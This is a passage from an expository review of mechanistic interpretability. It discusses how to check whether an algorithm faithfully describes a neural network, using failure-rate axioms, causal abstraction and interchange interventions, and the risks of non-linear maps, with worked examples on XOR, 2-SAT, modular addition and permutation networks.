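According to the account, the first block parses the formula into a list of clauses. At the position of each clause's second literal (a literal is a variable or its negation), attention goes mainly to that clause's two literals, so the representation there can describe the whole clause. The second block tests assignments. Only 35 of its 512 hidden neurons noticeably influence the answer, and Palumbo and colleagues leave out one of these because it is rarely and only weakly active. The other 34 all push the answer towards "satisfiable", and each responds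 mainly to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The last step works roughly like an "or", so the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

This is a brute-force method. Efficient algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but the network doesn't need one because there are only 32 possible assignments and it has 34 neurons to check them.

The account has three components, divided after the clause list and again after the evaluating neurons. At the first division, the abstraction map compares each clause's representation with the typical representation of every possible clause and chooses the most similar. At the second, it counts a neuron as on if its activation is above 0.5. The algorithm's state at this second division is a list of 34 true-or-false values, and an input counts as a failure if any of them is wrong.

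### Better on the neurons, worse on the outputs

Palumbo and colleagues give two descriptions of when each neuron is on. The simpler one lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is on if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees with at most four leaves, which can also require that an assignment not satisfy the formula. For example, under the simpler description, neuron 36 is on if TTFFF (the assignment that makes x₀ and x₁ true and the other three variables false) satisfies the formula. The tree also requires that FTFTF not satisfy it.

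| | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| ε for predicting the 34 neurons | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| ε for the output, with the prediction put in place of the neurons | 0.0128 | 0.00290 |

The paper's ε values are upper confidence limits rather than observed failure rates, but with 80,000 test formulas the two are close. The trees are clearly better at predicting the neurons' behaviour, but the simple lists are better at preserving the network's answer. The answer changes on roughly 200 of the test formulas with the lists, against 1,000 with the trees. That difference is far too large to be chance, though Palumbo and colleagues regard the two descriptions as similar in this respect.

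They don't explain the reversal, but their published lists of conditions suggest an explanation. In the trees, the assignments TFTFF and TTTFT appear only after a "not". If a formula's only solution is TFTFF, no tree predicts an active neuron, and the account wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable. The same error can occur when a formula has two solutions. The tree for neuron 36 requires TTFFF to satisfy the formula and FTFTF not to, while the tree for neuron 150 requires the opposite. If these two assignments are the formula's only solutions, neither tree predicts an active neuron, and nor does any other tree.

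The simple lists have no "not", and they include both of the missing assignments. Lists that together covered all 32 assignments would test satisfiability exactly, whatever the neurons really do. An exact test would disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, which is 0.24% of formulas, based on its test accuracy. The observed disagreement is about 0.26%. The simple account apparently preserves the outputs so well because it solves the task, as the network nearly always does.

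Its low ε on outputs is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism. Any correct account of 2-SAT agrees with the network about as often, just as A1, A2 and A3 all agree with the XOR network. The replacement tests the network's last step, because the network's output layer processes the substituted values, but it doesn't test whether the neurons would have had those values.

Even the match at the last step relies partly on amplifying neurons. The abstraction map counts a neuron as on above 0.5, but the concretisation map sets every neuron that should be on to 2, a level at which any single neuron can decide the answer. Without this amplification, ε for the output rises to 0.249 for the trees and 0.135 for the lists. Real neurons often stay below 2, so the network may have to add up evidence from several moderately active ones to reach "satisfiable", whereas the account uses a simple "or".

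Under the formal definition, an account has to satisfy all four axioms with the same ε, so its overall score is its worst score on any axiom. That score is 0.182 with the trees and 0.309 with the lists. The trees are therefore the better mechanistic account, but they are worse on outputs, which a single score doesn't show. The score is also strict, because all 34 predictions for a formula have to be right. If each failing formula had only one wrong neuron, the average tree would be wrong on about 0.5% of formulas.

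### What counts as the same state

To check the equivalence axioms, a researcher must define what makes two states equal. In the 2-SAT study, the first component reproduces the list of clauses with no failures if "a or b" and "b or a" count as the same clause. If the order within each clause must also match, ε is 0.849. Ignoring the order seems right here, because the order doesn't affect the logic and hardly affects the network's second block.

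The choice is less obvious for states made of real numbers. Palumbo and colleagues also test an existing account, by Nanda and others, of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. (Networks trained on this task can apparently learn other mechanisms, so the account concerns this network only.) It has three steps:

1. The network represents the inputs a and b by their sines and cosines at five frequencies.
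2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of a + b at each frequency, using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles.
3. For each possible answer c, it adds up the cosines of a + b − c over the five frequencies, and it returns the c with the largest total. All five cosines reach their maximum together when c is the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues had given evidence for properties similar to component equivalence and component replaceability, but none for the prefix versions. The new check found no failures of any of the four axioms, with ε = 0.000335, the upper limit one gets from about 8,900 test inputs without a failure.

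To get this result for the first step, Palumbo and colleagues round the sines and cosines to three decimal places. For the second step, they treat two states as equal if they have the same effect on everything downstream, both in the algorithm and in the network. If they instead round the second step's values to one decimal place, ε for both equivalence axioms rises from 0.000335 to 1, so essentially every input fails. The network's outputs and the replaceability results don't change.

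Because the failure occurs on essentially every input, the values that the abstraction map recovers from the network must differ noticeably from the exact sines and cosines. Rounding can exaggerate small differences, since 0.949 and 0.951 round to different values, but a deviation of 0.001 would cross a rounding boundary only about once in a hundred times, and each state has just ten numbers. Palumbo and colleagues accept that the network doesn't represent the algorithm's state exactly.

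Defining equality by downstream effects can hide a mismatch between an account and the network's internal states. In the XOR network, the states (0, 1) and (1, 0) of A2 both lead to the output 1. If we treat them as equal for that reason, A2 now passes every axiom, although the hidden layer still doesn't record which input bit was 1. The looser the definition of equality, the more a test of internal states becomes a test of outputs. The result for modular addition therefore supports the claim that the network's intermediate values have the effects the account assigns to them, but not the claim that they are the values the account describes.

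The abstraction maps must also be restricted. Suppose that, for positive x, a network computes 1/x at one step, but an account describes that step as computing x. If any function can serve as an abstraction map, α(z) = 1/z converts the network's value into the account's, and the axioms don't distinguish this account from the correct one. The map has done part of the computation that the account was supposed to describe. If only linear maps are allowed, the account fails, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x in at most two points. The maps in the modular-addition study are linear, which makes its success more informative.

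Interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs, can't distinguish these two accounts either. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the usual score for these interventions as graded. Palumbo and colleagues object that the score doesn't compare internal representations directly.

### How errors accumulate

An algorithm can be wrong on most inputs even if each of its steps is right on most inputs. Suppose every component satisfies component equivalence with an error of at most ε₀. The algorithm's state after i steps can be wrong only if it was already wrong after i − 1 steps or the i-th step fails on this input. The error therefore grows by at most ε₀ per step, which gives an upper bound of i·ε₀ after i steps. With ε₀ = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 after 100 steps, so it no longer rules out failure on every input. If each step failed independently with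 probability 0.01, the chance of getting all 100 steps right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Replaceability doesn't even have a limit of this kind without further assumptions, because a step that is harmless when it starts from the network's real state may be harmful when it starts from a slightly wrong one. Palumbo and colleagues derive a limit only by assuming that every component of the network is invertible and that the concretisation maps exactly undo the abstraction maps.

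In practice errors can also shrink. To see how they spread, Palumbo and colleagues damaged their own 2-SAT account by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this should spoil about 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the clause lists. Here are the resulting ε values, using the decision trees:

| | Clause list | Evaluating neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence, original account | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
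| Prefix equivalence, damaged account | 0.0955 | 0.212 | 0.0315 |
| Component equivalence, damaged account | 0.0942 | 0.182 | 0.00433 |

Component equivalence shows the damage only in the first column, because each later component starts from the network's real state. Prefix equivalence shows how the damage carries over to the neurons and the output. The output is wrong far less often than the neurons are, since an "or" over 34 values often gives the same answer when one of them changes. Adding up the component errors would give an upper limit of about 0.28 for the output error, far above the measured value of 0.0315.

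Testing one component at a time can miss errors in networks with parallel branches. Two attention heads may compute the same thing, and an account may describe both wrongly. If a test replaces only one head at a time, the other still supplies the right value, so the output doesn't change and the account passes. Replacing both at once would reveal the mistake. Palumbo and colleagues propose an axiom that covers all such combinations, but they say it can't be checked efficiently in its present form.

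### What the confidence intervals cover

Each ε in the study is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for a failure rate. If the test set were redrawn many times, the limit would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. When no failures occur in n tests, the limit is about 3/n. The 0.0000374 in the table is the limit for 80,000 formulas with no failures.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, with the maps, the threshold, the definition of equality and the distribution of inputs held fixed. The result for modular addition shows how much can depend on one of these choices. The interval also applies to each figure separately, so the chance that at least one figure in a table of twelve is too low may be well over 5%.

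Another assumption is that nobody adjusted the account after seeing the test results. Palumbo and colleagues derive both descriptions of the neurons from separate training data, which helps meet this assumption. A researcher who keeps revising an account until it passes would need a different kind of interval. Asiaee's paper covers tests that stay valid when the evaluation is adaptive.

An account with a low failure rate can also still fail on many inputs. There are more than 10¹⁸ ways to write ten clauses over five variables, so even a rate below 0.0000374 could leave trillions of formulas on which the account is wrong. These failures matter little if inputs keep coming from the same random generator, but a lot if someone chooses inputs to cause errors. Ladner and Althoff criticise interpretability research for rarely testing its stand-in networks on anything but clean data. They compute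 bounds that hold for every point in a region of activations, which sampling cannot provide.

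## Testing the match by intervention

An algorithm implies what would happen if one of its intermediate values were different. In A1, for example, the answer on input 01 would change from 1 to 0 if q, the "and" of the two bits, were 1 instead of 0. Researchers can test such claims on a network because they can overwrite any activation and then run the remaining layers. To test Palumbo and colleagues' replaceability axioms, they overwrite the network's whole state with one the algorithm has computed. More commonly, they overwrite one variable at a time with a value the network had on another input.

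### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues set out the theory behind this test, treating both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. The basic intervention replaces one or more mechanisms with constants. In the XOR network, setting h2 to 1 removes the mechanism h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1) but leaves the mechanisms for h1 and the output in place.

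An alignment connects the two models. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables, and a function from the group's values to the variable's values. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. For A1, we can assign h1 to p and h2 to q. We read p as 1 if h1 is above 0 and as 0 otherwise, q as the value of h2, and the output as 1 if it is above 0.5. (The earlier formula p = h1 − h2 gives the same values on the four inputs, but it uses both hidden units, so it doesn't fit this definition.)

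An alignment determines two maps. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Let run(L, i) be the state that the network L reaches under intervention i, and run(H, j) the state that the algorithm H reaches under intervention j. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

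τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i)).

Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. If the only interventions were choices of input, this would be close to the condition on a refinement mapping. But causal abstraction also covers states that the network would never reach by itself.

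### Swapping values in the XOR network

In an interchange intervention, the researcher takes a value from the network's run on one input, the source, and puts it into a run on another input, the base. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares the results. Each swapped value occurs on some real input, although the combination of values may not.

With 01 as the base and 11 as the source, we replace the base's h2 with the source's. In the network, h1 stays at 1 and h2 becomes 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which we read as 0. In A1, p stays at 1 and q becomes 1, so "p and not q" is also 0. If we exchange the two inputs, h1 stays at 2 and h2 becomes 0, so the network's output is 2, which we read as 1. In A1, p is 1 and q is 0, so the answer is also 1.

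Both swaps agree with A1 only after we threshold the output. The network outputs exactly 0 or 1 on the four ordinary inputs, but the swaps produce −1 and 2, so both would fail if we compared the raw outputs with A1's bits.

Swapping h1, h2 or both can produce six hidden states, and A1 gives the right answer on all of them:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs that produce this state | h1 − 2·h2 | Read as | p | q | A1 |
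|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 01 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | None | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | None | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network's output, read through the alignment, equals the algorithm's output. For A1 it is 100%. The measure is weaker than the definition of abstraction because it compares only outputs rather than every variable. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

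A3, which computes t = x + y and returns 1 if t is 1, does worse if we assign only h1 to t. Putting h1 from 11 into the run on 01 gives an output of 2, which we read as 1, but A3 returns 0 when t is 2. The network and A3 disagree on 5 of the 16 pairs of base and source, for an accuracy of 11/16, or about 69%. If we assign both hidden units to t, they agree on all 16 pairs. This is unsurprising, because every swap then replaces the whole hidden layer, so the network gives the answer it would give on the source.

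With that alignment, A3 covers only the three hidden states that real inputs produce. A1 also implies an answer for the other three, because it treats "or" and "and" as separate variables that can be changed one at a time. So A1 claims more than A3, and the swaps confirm the extra claim. A3 remains correct about everything it covers.

### Why these claims are added structure

The XOR specification has no term for h2 or for a run in which h2 has been replaced. Could some sentence about inputs and outputs still be equivalent to a claim about replacing h2?

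A variant of the network shows that none can. It keeps the hidden layer but replaces the output unit with a few units that return 1 when h1 is between 0.5 and 1.5 and ignore h2. The variant still gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs, but putting h2 from 11 into the run on 01 now leaves the answer at 1. Every sentence about inputs and outputs has the same truth value for both networks, while "this swap changes the answer to 0" is true only of the original. The claim is therefore added structure, and A1 remains a faithful refinement of H₄ even with all its claims about swaps included.

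The swaps could not have failed in the original network. Its output unit applies a threshold to a weighted sum of h1 and h2, and any such unit that answers correctly on the four inputs also passes all of A1's swaps. To get both 00 and 01 right, the unit must give h1 a positive weight. The state (2, 0) then has a larger sum than (1, 0), for which the unit already outputs 1, and the states (1, 1) and (0, 1) have smaller sums than (2, 1), for which it already outputs 0. Someone who knows the hidden values and the form of the output unit can work out the results without intervening. This is usually impossible in a deep network, so the experiment is more informative there.

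### Carving the network into different variables

A trained network rarely gives each variable of an algorithm its own neurons. One standard test case is hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts an earlier study that found no way to assign groups of neurons in a trained network to this algorithm's variables. The study succeeded after rotating the layer's activations, which means describing them along new axes that each mix several neurons.

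They call such a reversible change of variables a translation. In the XOR network, we can replace h1 and h2 with u = h1 − h2 and w = h2, and recover h1 as u + w. If we assign u to p and w to q, then putting w from the run on 11 into the run on 01 gives u = 1 and w = 1, so h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 0 rather than −1. Changing "and" while keeping "or" fixed now requires changing both hidden units.

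Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system after some translation from an admissible class C. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on C, which might include only rotations, all linear functions or every reversible function.

They use a small example to show what a broad class of translations allows. An algorithm takes four bits, computes b₁ (whether the first two match) and b₂ (whether the last two match), and returns whether b₁ equals b₂. A different system computes d₁ (whether the first two match) and then computes the final answer, d₂, directly from all four bits. It has no variable for whether the last two match. But the last two bits match exactly when d₁ equals d₂, so the pair (d₁, d₂) can be reversibly translated into (b₁, b₂), and under this translation the system implements the algorithm.

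The interventions become stranger in exchange. Setting b₁ to 1 corresponds to fixing d₁ at 1 and changing d₂'s rule so that it computes whether the last two bits match. This rewires part of the system rather than just overwriting a value. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would say this system doesn't really follow the algorithm.

### A map for almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if C includes every reversible function, the test can hardly ever fail. Their theorem has five assumptions:

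- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts or digital images.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so that no two inputs produce the same hidden state.
- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
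- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network on every interchange intervention, including swaps of values produced by earlier swaps.

The proof constructs a suitable map layer by layer. For each layer, it first deals with the hidden states that arise before any swap in that layer. There are only countably many of these, so the map can give each state new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole state. A lookup table can then recover any of the algorithm's variables from any one coordinate.

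A swap in the layer can combine coordinates from different states, and the map can still treat these new combinations in any way. The coordinates contain enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, so the map sends each new combination to an unused hidden state from which the network produces that answer. The network's remaining layers do run, but from a starting point selected to give the required result. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting.

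The theorem does not apply to the original XOR network because the network gives 01 and 10 the same hidden state. This also rules out A2, whose variables are r = (x and not y) and s = (y and not x), under any map. If r is set to 0, its value on the source 00, A2 returns 1 on the base 01, where s is 1, and 0 on the base 10, where s is 0. But the network starts both runs from the same hidden state and receives the same replacement, so it gives the same output in both.

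We can therefore rule out an algorithm if the network discards information the algorithm needs, however freely we choose the map. This test probably won't help much with large models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights gives different inputs different hidden states with probability 1. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state.

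### Can anyone find these maps?

The theorem proves only that a map exists. To see whether such maps can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained them on examples of swaps and measured their accuracy on swaps not used in training. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps (rotations and reflections), and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks.

Their most telling experiment involves networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and so does at least one of the others. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes "pairs 1 and 2 both match" and "pairs 2 and 3 both match", and returns whether either is true. The other, And-Or, computes "pair 2 matches" and "pair 1 or pair 3 matches", and returns whether both are true. They trained some networks to hold the variables of And-Or-And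 in the second layer and others to hold those of And-Or. The interchange intervention accuracies there were approximately:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps showed which of the two algorithms the researchers had trained into the network. Non-linear maps made the two practically indistinguishable, so a high score with such a map was no evidence for either.

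Sutter and colleagues also found that, with non-linear maps, an algorithm for indirect object identification perfectly matched untrained language models that couldn't do the task. In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The match was perfect for untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, though only the two largest learned the task when trained. On hierarchical equality, the match with an untrained network was over 80%.

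Under the full definition, an algorithm that solves the task can't match a network that gets the answers wrong, because the definition includes the run without interventions. But these accuracies count only runs with a swap. Most swaps create a combination that no input produces, and in those cases the map can make even an untrained network give the right answer. A network can therefore score 100% on swaps without solving the task, so researchers need to report its accuracy without interventions as well.

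Non-linear maps failed on one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object into an internal variable and does all the comparing in the last step. Accuracy stayed around 50%, about chance, with all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues reduced the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, a non-linear map reached over 99% on those 1,000. The map in the theorem presumably exists for this algorithm too, but it is too complicated for the reversible network to represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as showing that the required maps are strikingly hard to find, which fairly describes this case but not the others, where training found near-perfect maps.

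### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps. The usual argument is that later parts of the network can probably easily use any information that a linear function can extract from a layer. The results above also favour linear maps, which recovered the known algorithm. For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task during training, whereas a sufficiently complex non-linear map scored near 100% from the start.

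Sutter and colleagues find this pattern suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal justification. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps too may partly learn the task instead of revealing how the model does it.

The restriction can also exclude correct accounts. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this case, though they knew of no non-linear representation of a causal variable found in a pretrained language model. If a researcher allows only linear maps, a low score could mean either that the network lacks the variable or that it stores the variable in another form. The researcher has to assume how networks store information, which is one of the things interpretability researchers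 are trying to find out.

### Demanding that the map generalise

The alternative is to keep non-linear maps but test them on inputs unlike those used to find them. In the main language-model experiment, the held-back sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the maps, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still gave a perfect match and linear maps a fairly good one.

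I find this reply more promising because it removed the false match without assuming anything about how the network stores information. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one task and one layer of one model size. It also separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't, which an ordinary accuracy test would do. A harder test would be whether generalisation can distinguish And-Or from And-Or-And in a network trained to use one of them.

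Geiger, Harding and Icard give a more general argument for the same demand. They are inclined to accept the unrestricted definition of implementation, because even a contrived map lets someone control the system in the way the algorithm prescribes. If explanation is only about control and what would happen under interventions, such a map is enough. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much, because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, may want to know how it will behave after further training, and usually have only a loose idea of what the task includes.

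Their example is a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm for hierarchical equality and can tell up from down, we should expect the child to be able to compare shapes with arrows too. A map that works only because somebody fitted it to shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

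### When a free choice of map is harmless

For networks that meet the other four assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, a map exists exactly when the network solves the task. If the network solves the task, the theorem guarantees a map for any algorithm that also solves it. Conversely, if an algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network, the two give the same outputs when there is no intervention, so the network solves the task too. A match found without restricting the map therefore shows only that the network's outputs are correct, and gives no evidence about its mechanism.

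In program verification, an engineer who only wants to know whether a program's outputs satisfy a specification can use any valid refinement mapping, however contrived, because the mapping is just a step in a proof about those outputs.

A mechanistic account, by contrast, includes its map as part of the claim, and people may want to act on it. Someone who learns that h2 holds the "and" of the two inputs can predict that fixing h2 at 0 will turn the XOR network into one that computes inclusive or. The outputs are then 0, 1, 1 and 2, and we read the 2 as 1, so the prediction is correct. One could also make the network give these answers with a map like the one in the theorem, but only because whoever built the map had already used the algorithm to work them out.

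## Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

The two XOR networks from the earlier sections give the same four answers in different ways. A2 is a good account of the network that passes x and y on to its last step, but not of the original one. This doesn't threaten interpretability, because a specification leaves the method open. We can expect separately trained networks to differ, and a researcher can study each of them. The original network poses a harder problem, because A1 and A3 both match it. If several accounts of one network pass every test, finding one of them doesn't show that it is the mechanism.

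The two cases are easy to confuse in practice, because showing that two networks work differently requires the right account of each.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many networks placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face, but they didn't all seem to use the circles the same way.

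The clock algorithm, which Palumbo and colleagues tested, adds numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which a transformer's attention stage can do.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The average of 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15°, and so does the average of 0 and 1. The average of 6 and 7 lies directly opposite, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their average on this one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Doubling the angle does this, because 15° and 195° both become 30°. A network can double angles using absolute values instead of multiplication, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, because |z| = ReLU(z) +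 ReLU(−z).

Averaging fails for opposite points. The midpoint between 2 and 8 on a clock face is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 3 and 9, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, so the networks use several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

Suppose a circle places each number k at the angle wk. Its contribution to the score of a candidate answer c is then:

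- cos(w(a + b − c)) for the clock
- |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)) for the pizza

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the average from the centre. The pizza's score for the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart a and b are, while the clock's doesn't. Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with constant attention, which can't use attention to multiply, with an ordinary one:

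| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry, or how similarly the scores respond to small changes in a and in b | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance, which is 0 if a − b fully determines the correct answer's score | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They concluded that the network with constant attention used the pizza algorithm and the ordinary network used the clock algorithm. On single circles, the pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The specification covers only the final answer, so all these differences are structure that the mechanistic account adds.

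*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling step by listing the hidden layer's outputs for every input. This shows that the layer doubles angles but doesn't explain how.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks changed from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and some appeared to mix the two. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers used circles, so these two algorithms don't describe most of the networks.

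Networks can also differ when they share an architecture. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, a task that extends XOR to long sequences. All 30 were always right. A set of hidden units counted as carrying the answer if interchange interventions on it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The difference in size doesn't prove that the algorithms differ, since one network might spread the same variable over more units.

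### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction between the clock and the pizza in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each hidden unit responds to a group of answers close together on one circle, and combining several circles leaves a single answer.

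McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Their claim is compatible with the original distinction because the clock and the pizza are the same only at a coarser level of description. By Lamport's standard, they remain different algorithms, since their intermediate values differ.

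Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs naturally. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. In each, they examined the values entering all the hidden units that used the same circle. A clock should arrange the input pairs around a circle according to their sum. In both networks, however, the pairs filled a flat disc, as averaging predicts, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. They also prove that the clock's arrangement essentially can't arise if each hidden unit receives one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b, given some conditions on how the waves line up.

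This is strong evidence against a literal clock in that network, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the two are very close on every measure, but they label the difference in gradient symmetry as very strong in their table. They also find that ordinary attention gives a few hidden units a term that depends on a + b, which is what the clock computes. It therefore seems to perform a small part of the clock's computation in a network that mostly averages. The two papers from 2025 share several authors, so an independent check would be useful.

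Averaging might also explain why the intermediate values didn't quite match when Palumbo and colleagues tested the clock account, though this is only a guess. The pizza algorithm's values shrink as a and b move apart, which could produce this kind of mismatch.

Researchers haven't settled on one view. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still presents the clock as the mechanism of the standard network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the clock and the pizza as separate solutions, though it cites the work that unifies them.

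### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

A permutation is a reordering of items, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Two research teams studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to multiply the 120 permutations of five items, and the teams proposed different mechanisms.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b to get the matrix for their product, and gives the highest score to the answer that matches this product. The paper reports finding the matrices for a and b in the part of the network that encodes the inputs, and the matrix for the product in the hidden layer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

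Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached what they call completely different conclusions. In their account, each hidden unit tests whether the product belongs to a particular family of permutations, called a coset. One such family contains every permutation that puts item 1 in position 5. A unit adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the two sum to zero if and only if the product is in the family. There are 25 families of the form "item i is in position j", and a permutation can be identified from the ones it belongs to. They noticed that the numbers entering almost every hidden unit took only a few values, which corresponded to cosets, and then tested the account with interventions.

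The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. We can write a permutation of five items as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if item i is in position j, and 0s elsewhere. These matrices multiply in the same way as the permutations, so each entry of the product's matrix records whether the product puts item i in position j. A researcher should therefore be able to find that matrix in the hidden layer even if the network works by testing cosets. (The matrices in *A Toy Model of Universality* are smaller building blocks of such matrices, but the same argument applies.) Finding it doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ in how the network computes the product, and the coset account has the advantage of explaining this step using only what a ReLU unit does, which is to add its inputs and replace negative totals with zero.

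McCracken and colleagues think the coset result refutes the claim that a single matrix-based algorithm covers all such tasks. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this dispute. They report that a third paper, by Wu and others, found both accounts partly correct but not comparable, because the teams had used different methods. It seems no experiment clearly ruled out either account.

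Both papers had passed peer review, and Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability needs shared guidelines for checking such claims. Guidelines would help if the teams disagreed only because they ran different tests, but not if both accounts could pass the same tests.

### Counting the accounts of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied how often this happens, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, they call a mechanistic account identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained on XOR. They considered only accounts made of logic gates and searched for them in two orders.

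One search starts with the circuit. It removes units and connections in every possible combination and keeps each circuit that still gives all the right answers. It then tries to assign a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to every unit in each circuit so that the gates' values are consistent with the activations. This search does not intervene on the units' values.

The other search starts with an algorithm, written as a formula for XOR. It looks for units that could hold the formula's intermediate values and accepts a location only if every interchange intervention gives the result the formula predicts.

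| Search | What passed for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with 45,543 interpretations between them |
| Algorithm first | Both of the algorithms tried, in a total of 159 locations |

They repeated the searches on many networks trained on different logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. These figures exclude networks for which no account passed. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to about four gates. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had multiple accounts.

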